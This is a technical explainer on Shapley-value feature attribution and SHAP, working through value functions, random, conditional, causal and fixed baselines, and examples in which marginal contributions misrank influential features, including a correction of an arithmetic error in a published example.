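# The marginal contribution of a feature to a model's output, and why it can misrank influential features

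## What a marginal contribution measures

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input a score. Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income, age and debts and returns a probability of default. Someone who has to defend or contest that figure wants to know how much each input affected it. Many attribution methods build their scores from marginal contributions. A marginal contribution is the change in the model's expected output when one more input's value becomes known. SHAP, the best-known method and software package of this kind, averages many of these changes into one score per input, and people then read the scores as a ranking.

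Ranking features by marginal contribution can place an input that strongly drives the output below a weaker one, or a strongly negative input above a mildly negative one. Explaining why requires going through the calculation in some detail and separating at least four meanings of "influential".

### The value function

A feature is one input to the model, such as a column in a table, a word in a sentence, or a passage in a prompt. For a trained model f and a particular input x, the output to explain is f(x). A classifier returns a number for every class, so the analyst first picks which class's number to explain. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, start with the example of a woman travelling third class on the Titanic. The prior chance of survival was 32%, and a simple classifier gave her 67%. Her sex raised the figure,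 so its contribution is positive. Her ticket class and, slightly, her being an adult lowered it, so their contributions are negative. All three signs would reverse if the analyst explained her probability of dying instead.

To measure how much a feature pushes the output, the analyst treats only some of the features as known. The features in the known set S keep their values from the input x, and a rule called a baseline fills in the others. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output under these conditions. If S is empty, v(S) is the expected output without any information about x, and if S contains every feature, v(S) is f(x). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that most models cannot run on an input with arbitrary gaps, so some baseline is unavoidable. A different baseline can change every number that follows.

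The marginal contribution of feature i to a known set S is then a subtraction:

v(S with i) − v(S)

A positive result means that learning the value of i raised the expected output, and a negative result means that it lowered it.

In a linear model with independent features, a feature's marginal contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. This is the same whatever else is already known, so there is no need to average over different sets of known features. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) uses the model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, where each feature is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Both features average zero, so the expected output with nothing known is 4. At the input (1/2, 1/3), learning x₁ adds 1 and learning x₂ subtracts 1, so the output is still 4 even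 though both features affect it.

### An example in which the order matters

When features interact, a feature's marginal contribution can depend on which other features are already known. For example, suppose a model has two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 2a + b + 3ab. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the output is 6. If missing features are set to 0, the value function is 0 with nothing known, 2 with only a known, 1 with only b known, and 6 with both known.

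If a becomes known first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 2, and b then raises it from 2 to 6. If b becomes known first, it raises the expected output by 1, and a then raises it by 5. The term 3ab is zero until both features are present, so its full value is included in the contribution of whichever feature comes second.

| Order | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
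| a, then b | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| b, then a | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

The bottom row gives the Shapley values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko derived Shapley values another way in 2010. Their method lets each feature keep what it contributes alone (2 for a, 1 for b) and splits the interaction of 3 equally between the two features that produce it. This also gives 3.5 for a and 2.5 for b, and they proved that the two methods agree for any number of features.

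The leave-one-out score takes less computation because it uses only one of these marginal contributions, the one a feature makes when all the other features are already known. Here it is 5 for a and 4 for b, which together exceed the whole output. The score can also be zero for features that seem to matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true. Hiding either value alone leaves the expression certainly true, so both leave-one-out scores are zero, although nothing except these two values makes the expression true.

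Averaging a feature's marginal contribution over all orders in which the features can be revealed gives credit to both features when either alone would determine the output. For example, a model returns the OR of two features, both of which are 1. If each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before it is revealed, the chance of a true result is 3/4 when neither value is known and 1 once either is known. The feature revealed first therefore contributes 1/4 and the other contributes nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/8.

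### The Shapley value in general

With n features there are n! orders in which they can become known. The Shapley value φ of feature i is the average of its marginal contributions over all of them. Many orders place the same features before i, so it saves work to group them by the known set S that i joins:

φ(i) = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

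Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of all n! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The features in S can be ordered in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining ones in (n − |S| − 1)! ways after it. For three features, the empty set gets weight 1/3, each of the two sets with one other feature gets 1/6, and the set with both other features gets 1/3.

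Every size of known set therefore carries the same total weight. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) write the formula as the plain mean of a feature's average marginal contributions over known sets of each size, from 0 to n − 1. The average for size n − 1 is the leave-one-out score. Weighting each size equally is a choice, and Kwon and Zou dispute it.

The number of known sets doubles with every added feature, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, meaning that no known algorithm stays fast in all cases as the features multiply. In practice, software estimates them. The sampling procedure that Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe in their 2014 paper is easy to follow:

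- Draw a random order of the features and a random row of data.
- Build an input that takes the features before i from x, and everything else, including i, from the random row.
- Build a second input that is identical except that i now also has its value from x.
- Run the model on both and record the difference.

As the number of samples grows, the average of these differences converges to the Shapley value for a baseline that treats the features as independent. With few samples, two features with close scores can be ranked in the wrong order by chance, which more samples will correct. The misrankings discussed here remain even when the Shapley values are calculated exactly.

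The formula also shows when a ranking of two features is safe. The Shapley value of feature i minus that of feature j equals a weighted sum of v(S with i) − v(S with j) over the sets S of known features that contain neither, with every weight positive. So if adding i to each of these sets gives at least as high an expected output as adding j, i cannot get the lower score. Feature j can score higher only if adding it gives the higher expected output for some of these sets, and their weighted differences outweigh the rest.

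### Where the average comes from

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and share what the coalition earns. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The same formula applies to a model when features replace players and the model's output replaces the earnings.

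His justification was axiomatic. Four requirements, in the form now usual, leave only one possible way of scoring:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole difference between f(x) and the expected output with nothing known. In the example, 3.5 + 2.5 = 6.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every known set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any known set gets zero.
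- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

The value of these requirements for explaining a model is debatable. Efficiency makes the scores parts of a whole, which is convenient for a chart, but Kwon and Zou point out that it is unnecessary for a ranking, since multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. *Null importance* (2026) describes the dummy axiom as a one-way guarantee, because a feature that never matters gets a score of zero, but a score of zero does not prove that the feature never matters. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game-theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" but less innocent than the other requirements. It is hard to say what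 the sum of two games would mean to someone looking at a loan decision. Apart from symmetry, which requires certain features to tie, none of the four requirements directly compares one feature with another.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to individual predictions of classifiers in 2010. Their 2014 paper also covered regression models and reported an experiment with 122 participants, whose results suggested that such explanations improved people's understanding of a model. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee gave the method its current name and did much to popularize it. They showed that six existing explanation techniques share one form, a sum of per-feature effects, and that only Shapley values satisfy three properties within that form. One of these properties, consistency, requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the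 other features, that feature's score must not fall. Consistency compares one feature across two models, so it does not guarantee that the more influential of two features in the same model will score higher. According to *MinShap* (2026), Shapley values have since become one of the most widely used approaches to feature attribution.

### Four meanings of "influential"

The scores are widely used, but people interpret them differently. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Part of the problem may be that "this feature was influential" sounds like one claim but can mean several things.

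A rejected loan applicant who calls a feature influential probably means that the output changes when the feature is varied. In the model 2a + b + 3ab at (1, 1), switching a off lowers the output by 5 and switching b off lowers it by 4, which here are the leave-one-out scores. Kumar and colleagues use a model with a single feature to show that a Shapley value is a poor guide to this kind of influence. The output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a person with x = 1 the output is 2, and the average output is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. An output of 2 is the maximum, so any change to x would lower it, but the person might conclude from the positive value that a higher x would raise it.

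The score of +2 is still correct in one sense, because this person's output is 2 above average and the only feature accounts for all of the difference. In this sense, a feature has influence if its value shifts the expected output away from the average, and the Shapley value was built to measure this kind of influence. Kumar and colleagues phrase the matching question as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output. They add that there may be no possible input that would produce the average output, so the comparison can be with a case nobody would have expected.

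Kwon and Zou instead call a feature influential to the extent that knowing its value recovers the prediction. They measure the gap between f(x) and the expected output given that feature alone, and a smaller gap means more influence. In the running example, the expected output is 2 when a is known, which is 4 away from the actual output of 6. When b is known, the gap is 5. So a is again more influential, though in other models the feature with the smaller gap may not have the larger Shapley value. For longer rankings, they add the top-ranked features one at a time and sum the gaps that remain after each addition.

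Finally, a feature can be called influential if fixing its value guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, with no averaging involved. With a held at 1, the output can be 2 or 6, and with b held at 1, it can be 1 or 6. Only fixing both guarantees 6, so a and b are equally influential in this sense. Research on such guarantees looks for sets of features that suffice to preserve an output or to change it. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) treats three tasks as separate computational problems: finding the smallest change that alters a prediction, computing Shapley values, and deciding whether a feature is redundant.

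A feature's average contribution can differ widely from its role in guaranteeing the output. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) presents a small regression tree (a model that reaches its output through a series of tests) in which feature 1 has a SHAP score of zero and feature 2 does not. These scores disagree with both the sets of features that guarantee the output and the changes that would alter it. The paper proposes keeping Shapley's average but replacing the value function, which changes the quantity being averaged.

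Whether the leave-one-out scores of zero for "1 OR 1" are correct depends on what influence is taken to mean. Changing either value alone leaves the result the same, so the zeros are right for a question like the loan applicant's. But knowing either value is enough to determine the result, and fixing either one guarantees it, so zero is badly wrong for those purposes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko called the zeros an incorrect explanation, and they are incorrect for someone asking what makes the expression true. A ranking of features can likewise be wrong under one meaning of influence and correct under another.

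Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. Disagreement is common; they cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be identical order). But "ill-posed" seems too strong once a reader has specified which kind of influence they mean. Whether the output changes when b is switched off has a definite answer, and a score offered as that answer can be wrong.

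## How missing features are filled in

If only an applicant's income is known, the baseline determines which values the model receives for their age and debts. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes two baselines as common, the random and the conditional. Other researchers prefer a fixed reference or a causal baseline. Switching baselines can reverse a ranking even when the model uses only one feature.

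### The four baselines

In the formulas below, x_S stands for the values of the known features, and "rest" marks all the others.

A fixed reference baseline gives each missing feature a preset value r, such as zero or the mean:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest)

Filling in missing features with their values from a reference input r takes one run of the model per known set and no data beyond what the analyst used to choose r. But the scores depend on that choice. If a feature's value equals its reference value, adding the feature to the known set doesn't change the model's output, so the feature scores zero however heavily the model relies on it. In an image model with black as the reference colour, for example, black pixels always score zero.

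A random baseline fills the gaps from a randomly drawn row of data, X, and averages over many draws:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes the resulting scores as fixed-reference scores averaged over random references. The method needs a sample of data and one model run for each combination of a sampled row and a set of known features. Missing values taken from the same row keep their correlations with each other but not with the known features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) also lists a version that draws each missing feature separately, which removes the correlations among the missing features too.

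A conditional baseline draws the missing features only from cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) given X_S = x_S ]

This requires a conditional distribution for every set of known features, and 20 features have about a million such sets. Estimating these distributions by looking up matching rows in the data works badly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose values each appear only once in the data, as is likely with continuous measurements. Once any feature is known, the only matching row is the input itself, so whichever feature comes first is credited with the whole difference between the model's output for that input and its average output. Every feature comes first equally often, so they all get the same score, whatever the model does. Counting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear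 way to choose that distance.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) instead train a second model that either generates plausible missing values or predicts v(S) directly. The explanation then depends on how good this second model is.

A causal baseline, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose, draws the missing features as they would be if someone had set the known ones:

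v(S) = E[ f(X) given do(X_S = x_S) ]

The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside rather than observing it. A warm day is evidence that it is summer, but heating the air would not change the season. This baseline requires at least partial knowledge of which features cause which, and that knowledge generally cannot be learned from data on the features alone. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left causal variants out of their comparison because these often need assumptions or generative models that fast production systems cannot accommodate.

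If the features are independent, the random and conditional baselines give the same scores. When features are correlated, they can differ a lot.

### One model, several rankings

Suppose a model takes two features, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 3x₁, so it never uses x₂. The features are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The input to explain is (1, 2), which gives an output of 3.

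With two features there are only two orders, so the Shapley values are:

score of x₁ = ½ [v(x₁) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(both) − v(x₂)]

score of x₂ = ½ [v(x₂) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(both) − v(x₁)]

The random, conditional and causal baselines give the same expected output in three of the four cases needed here. It is 0 with nothing known, 3 with only x₁ known, and 3 with both known. The baselines can differ only when x₂ alone is known. If the expected output in that case is w, the scores are 3 − w/2 for x₁ and w/2 for x₂.

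Under the random baseline, x₁ is drawn independently of x₂ and averages 0, so w is 0 and the scores are 3 and 0.

Under the conditional baseline, a case with x₂ = 2 has an expected x₁ of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so w is 3 × 1.6 = 4.8. The only feature the model uses, x₁, scores 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. The unused feature, x₂, scores 2.4, which is four times as much.

| Baseline | Nothing known | x₁ known | x₂ known | Both known | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
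|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, x₁ = 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fixed reference, x₁ = 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 3 | 4.8 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Causal, x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal, x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | 3 | 4.8 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The conditional scores make sense as a record of changing expectations. Someone who learns only that x₂ = 2 should expect an output of 4.8. If they then learn that x₁ is 1, lower than x₂ suggested, they should lower that expectation to 3. So x₁ contributes −1.8 when it comes second and 3 when it comes first, which averages 0.6. But x₂'s score of 2.4 is wrong as a measure of how much the output would change if someone edited x₂, because the output would not change at all.

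The reversal happens only at some inputs. At (1, 1) the conditional scores are 1.8 and 1.2, so the used feature ranks first. The unused feature gets the higher score whenever 0.8x₂ is greater than x₁, which means the value of x₁ predicted from x₂ is higher than the actual one. This happens for about 23% of inputs with x₁ = 1.

With a fixed reference of x₁ = 1, every value in the table is 3, so both features score 0. These scores are correct as a measure of how each feature contributes to the difference between this output and the output at the reference, since the two outputs are equal. But it would be wrong to conclude from them that the model ignores both features.

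The causal scores depend on why x₁ and x₂ are correlated, which can't be determined from the model or the correlation alone. If x₁ causes x₂, or a third variable causes both, setting x₂ to 2 leaves the average x₁ at 0, and the scores are 3 and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 2 raises the average x₁ to 1.6, and the scores match the conditional ones.

Heskes and colleagues work through a linear model of this kind and split each score into two parts. The direct part comes from putting the feature's own value into the model while the other missing features keep their distribution. The indirect part comes from the shift this value causes in the other features. When x₂ causes x₁, x₂'s score of 2.4 is entirely indirect, and the random baseline captures only direct effects.

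Heskes and colleagues also discuss a variant that averages only over orders in which causes become known before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, only one order is left, and the scores become −1.8 for x₁ and 4.8 for x₂. The feature the model uses, x₁, now has a negative score, although its coefficient is positive and its value is above average. They think this variant may suit people who look for root causes, but they also show that it is fragile. Their example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. For an output of 1, each feature scores 1/4. Declaring that the first feature precedes the second, even if it has no causal effect on it, changes the scores to 0 and 1/2.

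### Two meanings of "interventional"

Papers use the word "interventional" for two different baselines. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use it for what this report calls the random baseline. So do Sarpong and Commey and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). But Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, uses it for the causal baseline. Heskes and colleagues chose "causal" because "interventional" already referred to the random baseline.

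For the model 3x₁, "interventional" scores could therefore be 3 and 0 or, if x₂ causes x₁, 0.6 and 2.4. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also swaps the labels, listing Frye and colleagues as interventional and Sundararajan and Najmi as "observational", the usual word for conditional. Frye and colleagues argue for conditioning, and Sundararajan and Najmi criticise it.

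Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional baseline in 2017, but because that is hard to compute, they approximated it with the random baseline by assuming independent features. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the random baseline in the first place. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

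### The case for giving unused features zero

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between a feature in the world and the number that goes into the model. An applicant's age may be related to their income, but typing a different age into the form does not change the income field. To find out how the model uses age, one should therefore set the age input and draw the other inputs from their usual distribution, without conditioning on age. This argument requires no causal knowledge about applicants, only the fact that a model's inputs determine its output.

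In one example, a model returns x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are binary and always equal. When both are 1, the conditional baseline gives each feature a score of 1/4, while the random baseline gives 1/2 to x₁ and zero to x₂.

This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero only for features that make no difference to the value function. Under the conditional baseline, x₂ does make a difference to it. In the 3x₁ example, learning x₂ moves the expected output from 0 to 4.8. Shapley's theorem still holds, but it no longer implies what people expect about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result loses its meaning when so many different value functions can go into the same formula.

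They also consider a fairness rule that forbids a model to use a certain feature. Even if the model complies, a conditional explanation may give that feature a large score, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model broke the rule. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. Seven of its ten features had coefficients of zero, yet the conditional baseline gave those seven non-zero scores.

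Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these are less convincing than their argument. They fitted linear models, some to smartphone motion data, and compared both kinds of score with what they treated as the true contribution, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The random-baseline scores came closer. But for a linear model, that "true" contribution is exactly the random-baseline Shapley value, so they assumed the result they meant to test.

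Critics of conditioning disagree about what should replace it. Sundararajan and Najmi object to the random baseline as well as to conditioning, and prefer a fixed reference. In one of their examples, the output is the sum of two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and the input is (2, 2). The first feature equals 2 with probability p and the second with probability q, so the random-baseline scores are 1 − p and 1 − q. If p and q differ, two equal values that the model treats identically get different scores, which Sundararajan and Najmi regard as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with the different scores, because the rarer value is further from its mean and so accounts for more of the difference between this output and the average. Their reply is convincing as an explanation of why this output is unusual, but much less so as an account of how the model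 treats its two inputs.

### The case against impossible inputs

The main objection to random draws is that they can combine values that never occur together. One might pair a known pregnancy with a male patient, or part of one handwritten digit with part of another. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. Frye and colleagues call this "garbage-in-garbage-out" and consider it the clearest reason to avoid the random baseline.

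Researchers have also criticized permutation importance for forcing the model to extrapolate. This related method shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's performance drops. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) makes this criticism. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats it and proposes three alternatives that reduce or remove the extrapolation.

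Extrapolation does no harm in the 3x₁ example. A draw may combine x₂ = 2 with x₁ = −2, which is very unlikely, but the output is still −6, as the formula requires. With a flexible model, the output at such an unlikely point can be arbitrary.

To show this, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector, an isolation forest, identified every outlier. A good explanation of an outlier should therefore give the first five features the five highest scores. For one outlier, the random baseline ranked the seventh feature above three of them. It failed to rank those five highest for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest.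 The conditional baseline made far fewer errors.

Random draws mixed readings of 0 with readings of 1, so the filled-in inputs were often outliers themselves. The marginal contributions then measured changes from one outlier to another. These scores correctly average the forest's responses to the mixed inputs, but they do little to explain why this particular point was flagged.

Frye and colleagues' second argument is that a random baseline can hide a model's dependence on a feature. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the dataset, the random-baseline score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar for both networks. If the original network was biased,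 the adjusted one was nearly as biased, but the random-baseline score would not have revealed it.

In the example from Janzing and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so a model that returns x₁ and one that returns x₂ give the same output on every real case. The random baseline assigns the whole score to x₁ for the first model and to x₂ for the second, while the conditional baseline splits the score equally between the two features for both models.

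Both sides appeal to fairness audits, but they worry about opposite errors. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor will fault a model that does not use a protected feature, while Frye and colleagues worry that an auditor will clear a model that infers the protected feature from other features. Both can happen, and which one counts as an error depends on whether the rule forbids using the feature or forbids results that correlate with it.

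### Choosing and reporting a baseline

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the random and conditional baselines should depend on the application. The random baseline is "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses, while the conditional baseline is "true to the data" because it accounts for correlations among features.

This seems right but incomplete. Frye and colleagues support the second label with an experiment on survey data, in which a model used people's consumption of ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of those ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the single original model. Conditional scores can thus show which features carry information about the outcome,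 but this is not the same as showing how a given model uses them.

The two labels leave out causes, however. Heskes and colleagues imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. The random baseline gives identical explanations for two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter. Yet 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter, and many people would want the explanation to reflect that. They would need a causal baseline, and would have to defend the causal assumptions behind it.

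Random or fixed-reference scores fit better when the rejected applicant wants to know what happens if one entry on the form changes, provided the model behaves sensibly on the mixed inputs. Conditional scores are the wrong tool for that question. An applicant who plans to make a real-life change, such as paying off a debt, is asking a causal question, because the payment may also affect other entries.

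Readers can't tell from the scores alone which baseline produced them, so Sarpong and Commey advise in their 2026 survey that a published ranking should include the assumptions behind it, including the value function. For the 3x₁ model, that would mean writing "0.6 and 2.4, conditional baseline, Gaussian features" instead of just "0.6 and 2.4". It would also help to say how the analyst estimated the conditional distribution, since matching rows and a trained generator can give different results.

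An explanation can state its baseline and still not help the people who use it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight variants of the Shapley value with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No variant made participants' decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but explanations made participants more confident.

### An error in a published example

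Lu argues that both the random and the conditional baseline can misrank features, and gives a small linear example in an appendix. The model is x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two are always equal. For the input (1, 0), Lu reports conditional scores of 3/2 and −1/2 and concludes that such explanations could be misleading.

These scores contain an arithmetic error. The average output is 1 and the output at (1, 0) is also 1, so the scores must add up to 0, but Lu's add up to 1. By Lu's own formulas, the expected output is 1 with nothing known, 2 with x₁ = 1 known, 0 with x₂ = 0 known, and 1 with both known. The scores should be:

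x₁: ½ (2 − 1) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1

x₂: ½ (0 − 1) + ½ (1 − 2) = −1

Leaving out the 1 for the case with nothing known produces exactly 3/2 and −1/2, so this is probably where the error came from.

Even with the correct numbers, the example does not support the conclusion. The features are always equal, so the input (1, 0) has probability zero. At the two inputs that can occur, the random and conditional baselines both give each feature a score of 1/2 at (1, 1) and −1/2 at (0, 0). Lu also faults the random baseline for giving the two features different scores, but it does so only at impossible inputs. The model of Janzing and colleagues, which returns x₁ alone, would have supported the argument against conditioning at an input that does occur.

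The error does not affect Lu's main example, a film review in which the words that fill a gap carry their own sentiment. Nor does it affect the proposed remedy, which is to favour replacements that reveal little about the output.

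## When the replacement matters as much as the feature

Every baseline except a single fixed reference fills the gaps with a range of values, and a marginal contribution compares a feature's actual value with that range. Under the random baseline, for example, the marginal contribution of feature i to the known set S is the average, over many draws of X, of

f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) − f(x_S, X_i, X_rest)

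Only feature i differs between the two inputs. If the drawn values raise or lower the output as much as the actual value does, the average difference is close to zero, however strongly the model responds to the feature. A feature that the model responds to less strongly can then score higher if its value is unusual.

### An exact case

Suppose a model outputs 10x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and average 5 and 1. At the input (5.1, 4) the output is 55, which is 4 above the average output of 51. Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average, as Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, also do for such models, gives the scores:

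x₁: 10 × (5.1 − 5) = 1

x₂: 1 × (4 − 1) = 3

Raising x₁ by one unit moves the output ten times as far as raising x₂ by one unit, yet x₂ gets three times the score because the value of x₁ is close to its mean, and replacing it changes the output little on average. The example contains no correlation, interaction or sampling error that could otherwise explain the difference.

The same thing happens with negative features. If the model is −10x₁ − x₂, the scores are −1 and −3, so a ranking from highest to lowest puts the strongly negative x₁ above the weakly negative x₂. The sign of a score can also mislead. In the original model, an x₁ of 4.9 would score −1, even though increasing x₁ always raises the output.

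*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) loosely describes a SHAP score as the average effect of setting a feature to its actual value, and points out that this leaves open which distribution to average over. For the input (5.1, 4), the answer decides the ranking:

| Values that replace (5.1, 4) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the whole dataset, averaging (5, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Zero for both features | 51 | 4 |
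| Draws from a group averaging (4.2, 3.9) | 9 | 0.1 |
| Draws centred on the input itself | 0 | 0 |

Although the second row looks closest to the coefficients, it reflects the distance from zero, which may be a value that neither feature ever takes. A zero reference also makes scores depend on how the data is coded. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) notes that with this reference, anything coded as absent (0) always scores zero. Suppose that being in group A rather than group B adds 6 to a linear model's output. If A is coded as 1 and B as 0, a member of group B scores 0. If the codes are swapped and the model is adjusted to keep its outputs the same, the same member scores −6. A mean reference avoids this problem. If the population is split equally between the groups, the member scores −3 under either coding.

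The mean is only one possible reference. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the scores. If x₁ in the example had a skewed distribution with a mean of 5 but a median of 4.5, using the median would raise its score from 1 to 6. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the lack of a neutral value as a reason people usually average over many references.

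The third row comes from choosing a comparison group. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) suggests using a clustering algorithm to pick a suitable group from the training data. For a rejected loan applicant, the group might be people with similar jobs. An income that is average for the whole population could be low for that group, which would change its score.

When the replacements are centred on the input itself, as in the last row, a linear model always gives scores of zero, because the draws above and below the actual value cancel out. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* found that these replacements give non-zero scores only for functions that are strongly nonlinear or strongly even (responding the same way to a rise and a fall).

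### Lu's film review

In text, the replacements are other words, which can affect the output as much as the original. Lu demonstrates this with the review "plot is fun but confusing" and a version of BERT, a Google language model, fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. The classifier labels the review negative, so the output to explain is the probability of the negative label, and a "positive" feature is a word that makes this label more likely.

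Lu compares the Shapley values with a reference ranking of the words, from most in favour of the negative label to most against it: "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun". "Plot" should therefore have the second-highest score.

To see why it might not, take the known set "is fun but". The first and last words are missing, and a language model fills them in to suit the words that remain. Lu reports two pairs of filled-in reviews:

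| With "plot" | Probability of negative | With a replacement | Probability of negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot is fun but brief | 0.0347 | practice is fun but brief | 0.5147 | −0.4800 |
| plot is fun but vague | 0.7113 | script is fun but vague | 0.8203 | −0.1090 |

In both pairs, "plot" makes the negative label less likely than its replacement does. The mean difference is about −0.29, so if these two pairs were the only draws, "plot" would make a clearly negative marginal contribution to this known set, even though it is the second most negative word in the review. Lu concludes that a highly influential positive feature can score below a less influential positive one, and a highly influential negative feature can score above a less influential negative one.

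The pairs show that a replacement can affect the output more than the original word, even when neither seems to express an opinion. Few readers would guess that "practice" makes a review sound worse than "plot" does. But changing the last word from "brief" to "vague" raises the probability for the review with "plot" from 0.03 to 0.71, a larger change than either replacement of "plot" produces.

### Asymmetric interaction

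Lu attributes the misranking to "asymmetric interaction" between the replacement and the other words. The idea comes from earlier work on reviews that contain words such as "not" and "funny". On its own, "funny" counts against a negative label, but together with "not" it counts in favour of one. Standard measures of interaction give such a pair a single number. In *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023) argue that "not" may change the contribution of "funny" differently from how "funny" changes the contribution of "not", so they score each direction separately.

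Their score for the effect of word j on word i takes i's marginal contribution when j is known and subtracts i's marginal contribution when j is not:

[v(S with i and j) − v(S with j)] − [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The score is a weighted sum of this quantity over all sets S that contain neither word. Swapping i and j only exchanges the two middle terms, which have the same sign, and the weights depend only on the size of S. So for two single words, the exact score is the same in both directions. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report different scores for "might" and "not" in "you might not buy the ideas". The difference must come from estimation, which used 500 samples, or from a calculation that differs from the published formula.

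The definition in Lu's later paper is different. It first measures how much information word i adds about the label y when the words in S are already known:

I(i | S) = log [ p(y | S with i) / p(y | S) ]

This is positive if learning i makes the label more likely. The asymmetric interaction from j to i is then:

φ(j → i) = average over S of [ I(i | S with j) − I(i | S) ] − average interaction of j with the other words

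The first part is the same in both directions, for the same reason as before. Only the second part, which the earlier paper did not have, makes the measure directional. A larger φ(j → i) than φ(i → j) means only that, on average, i interacts more positively than j with the rest of the review. It does not show that one word of the pair acts on the other, although the arrows suggest this.

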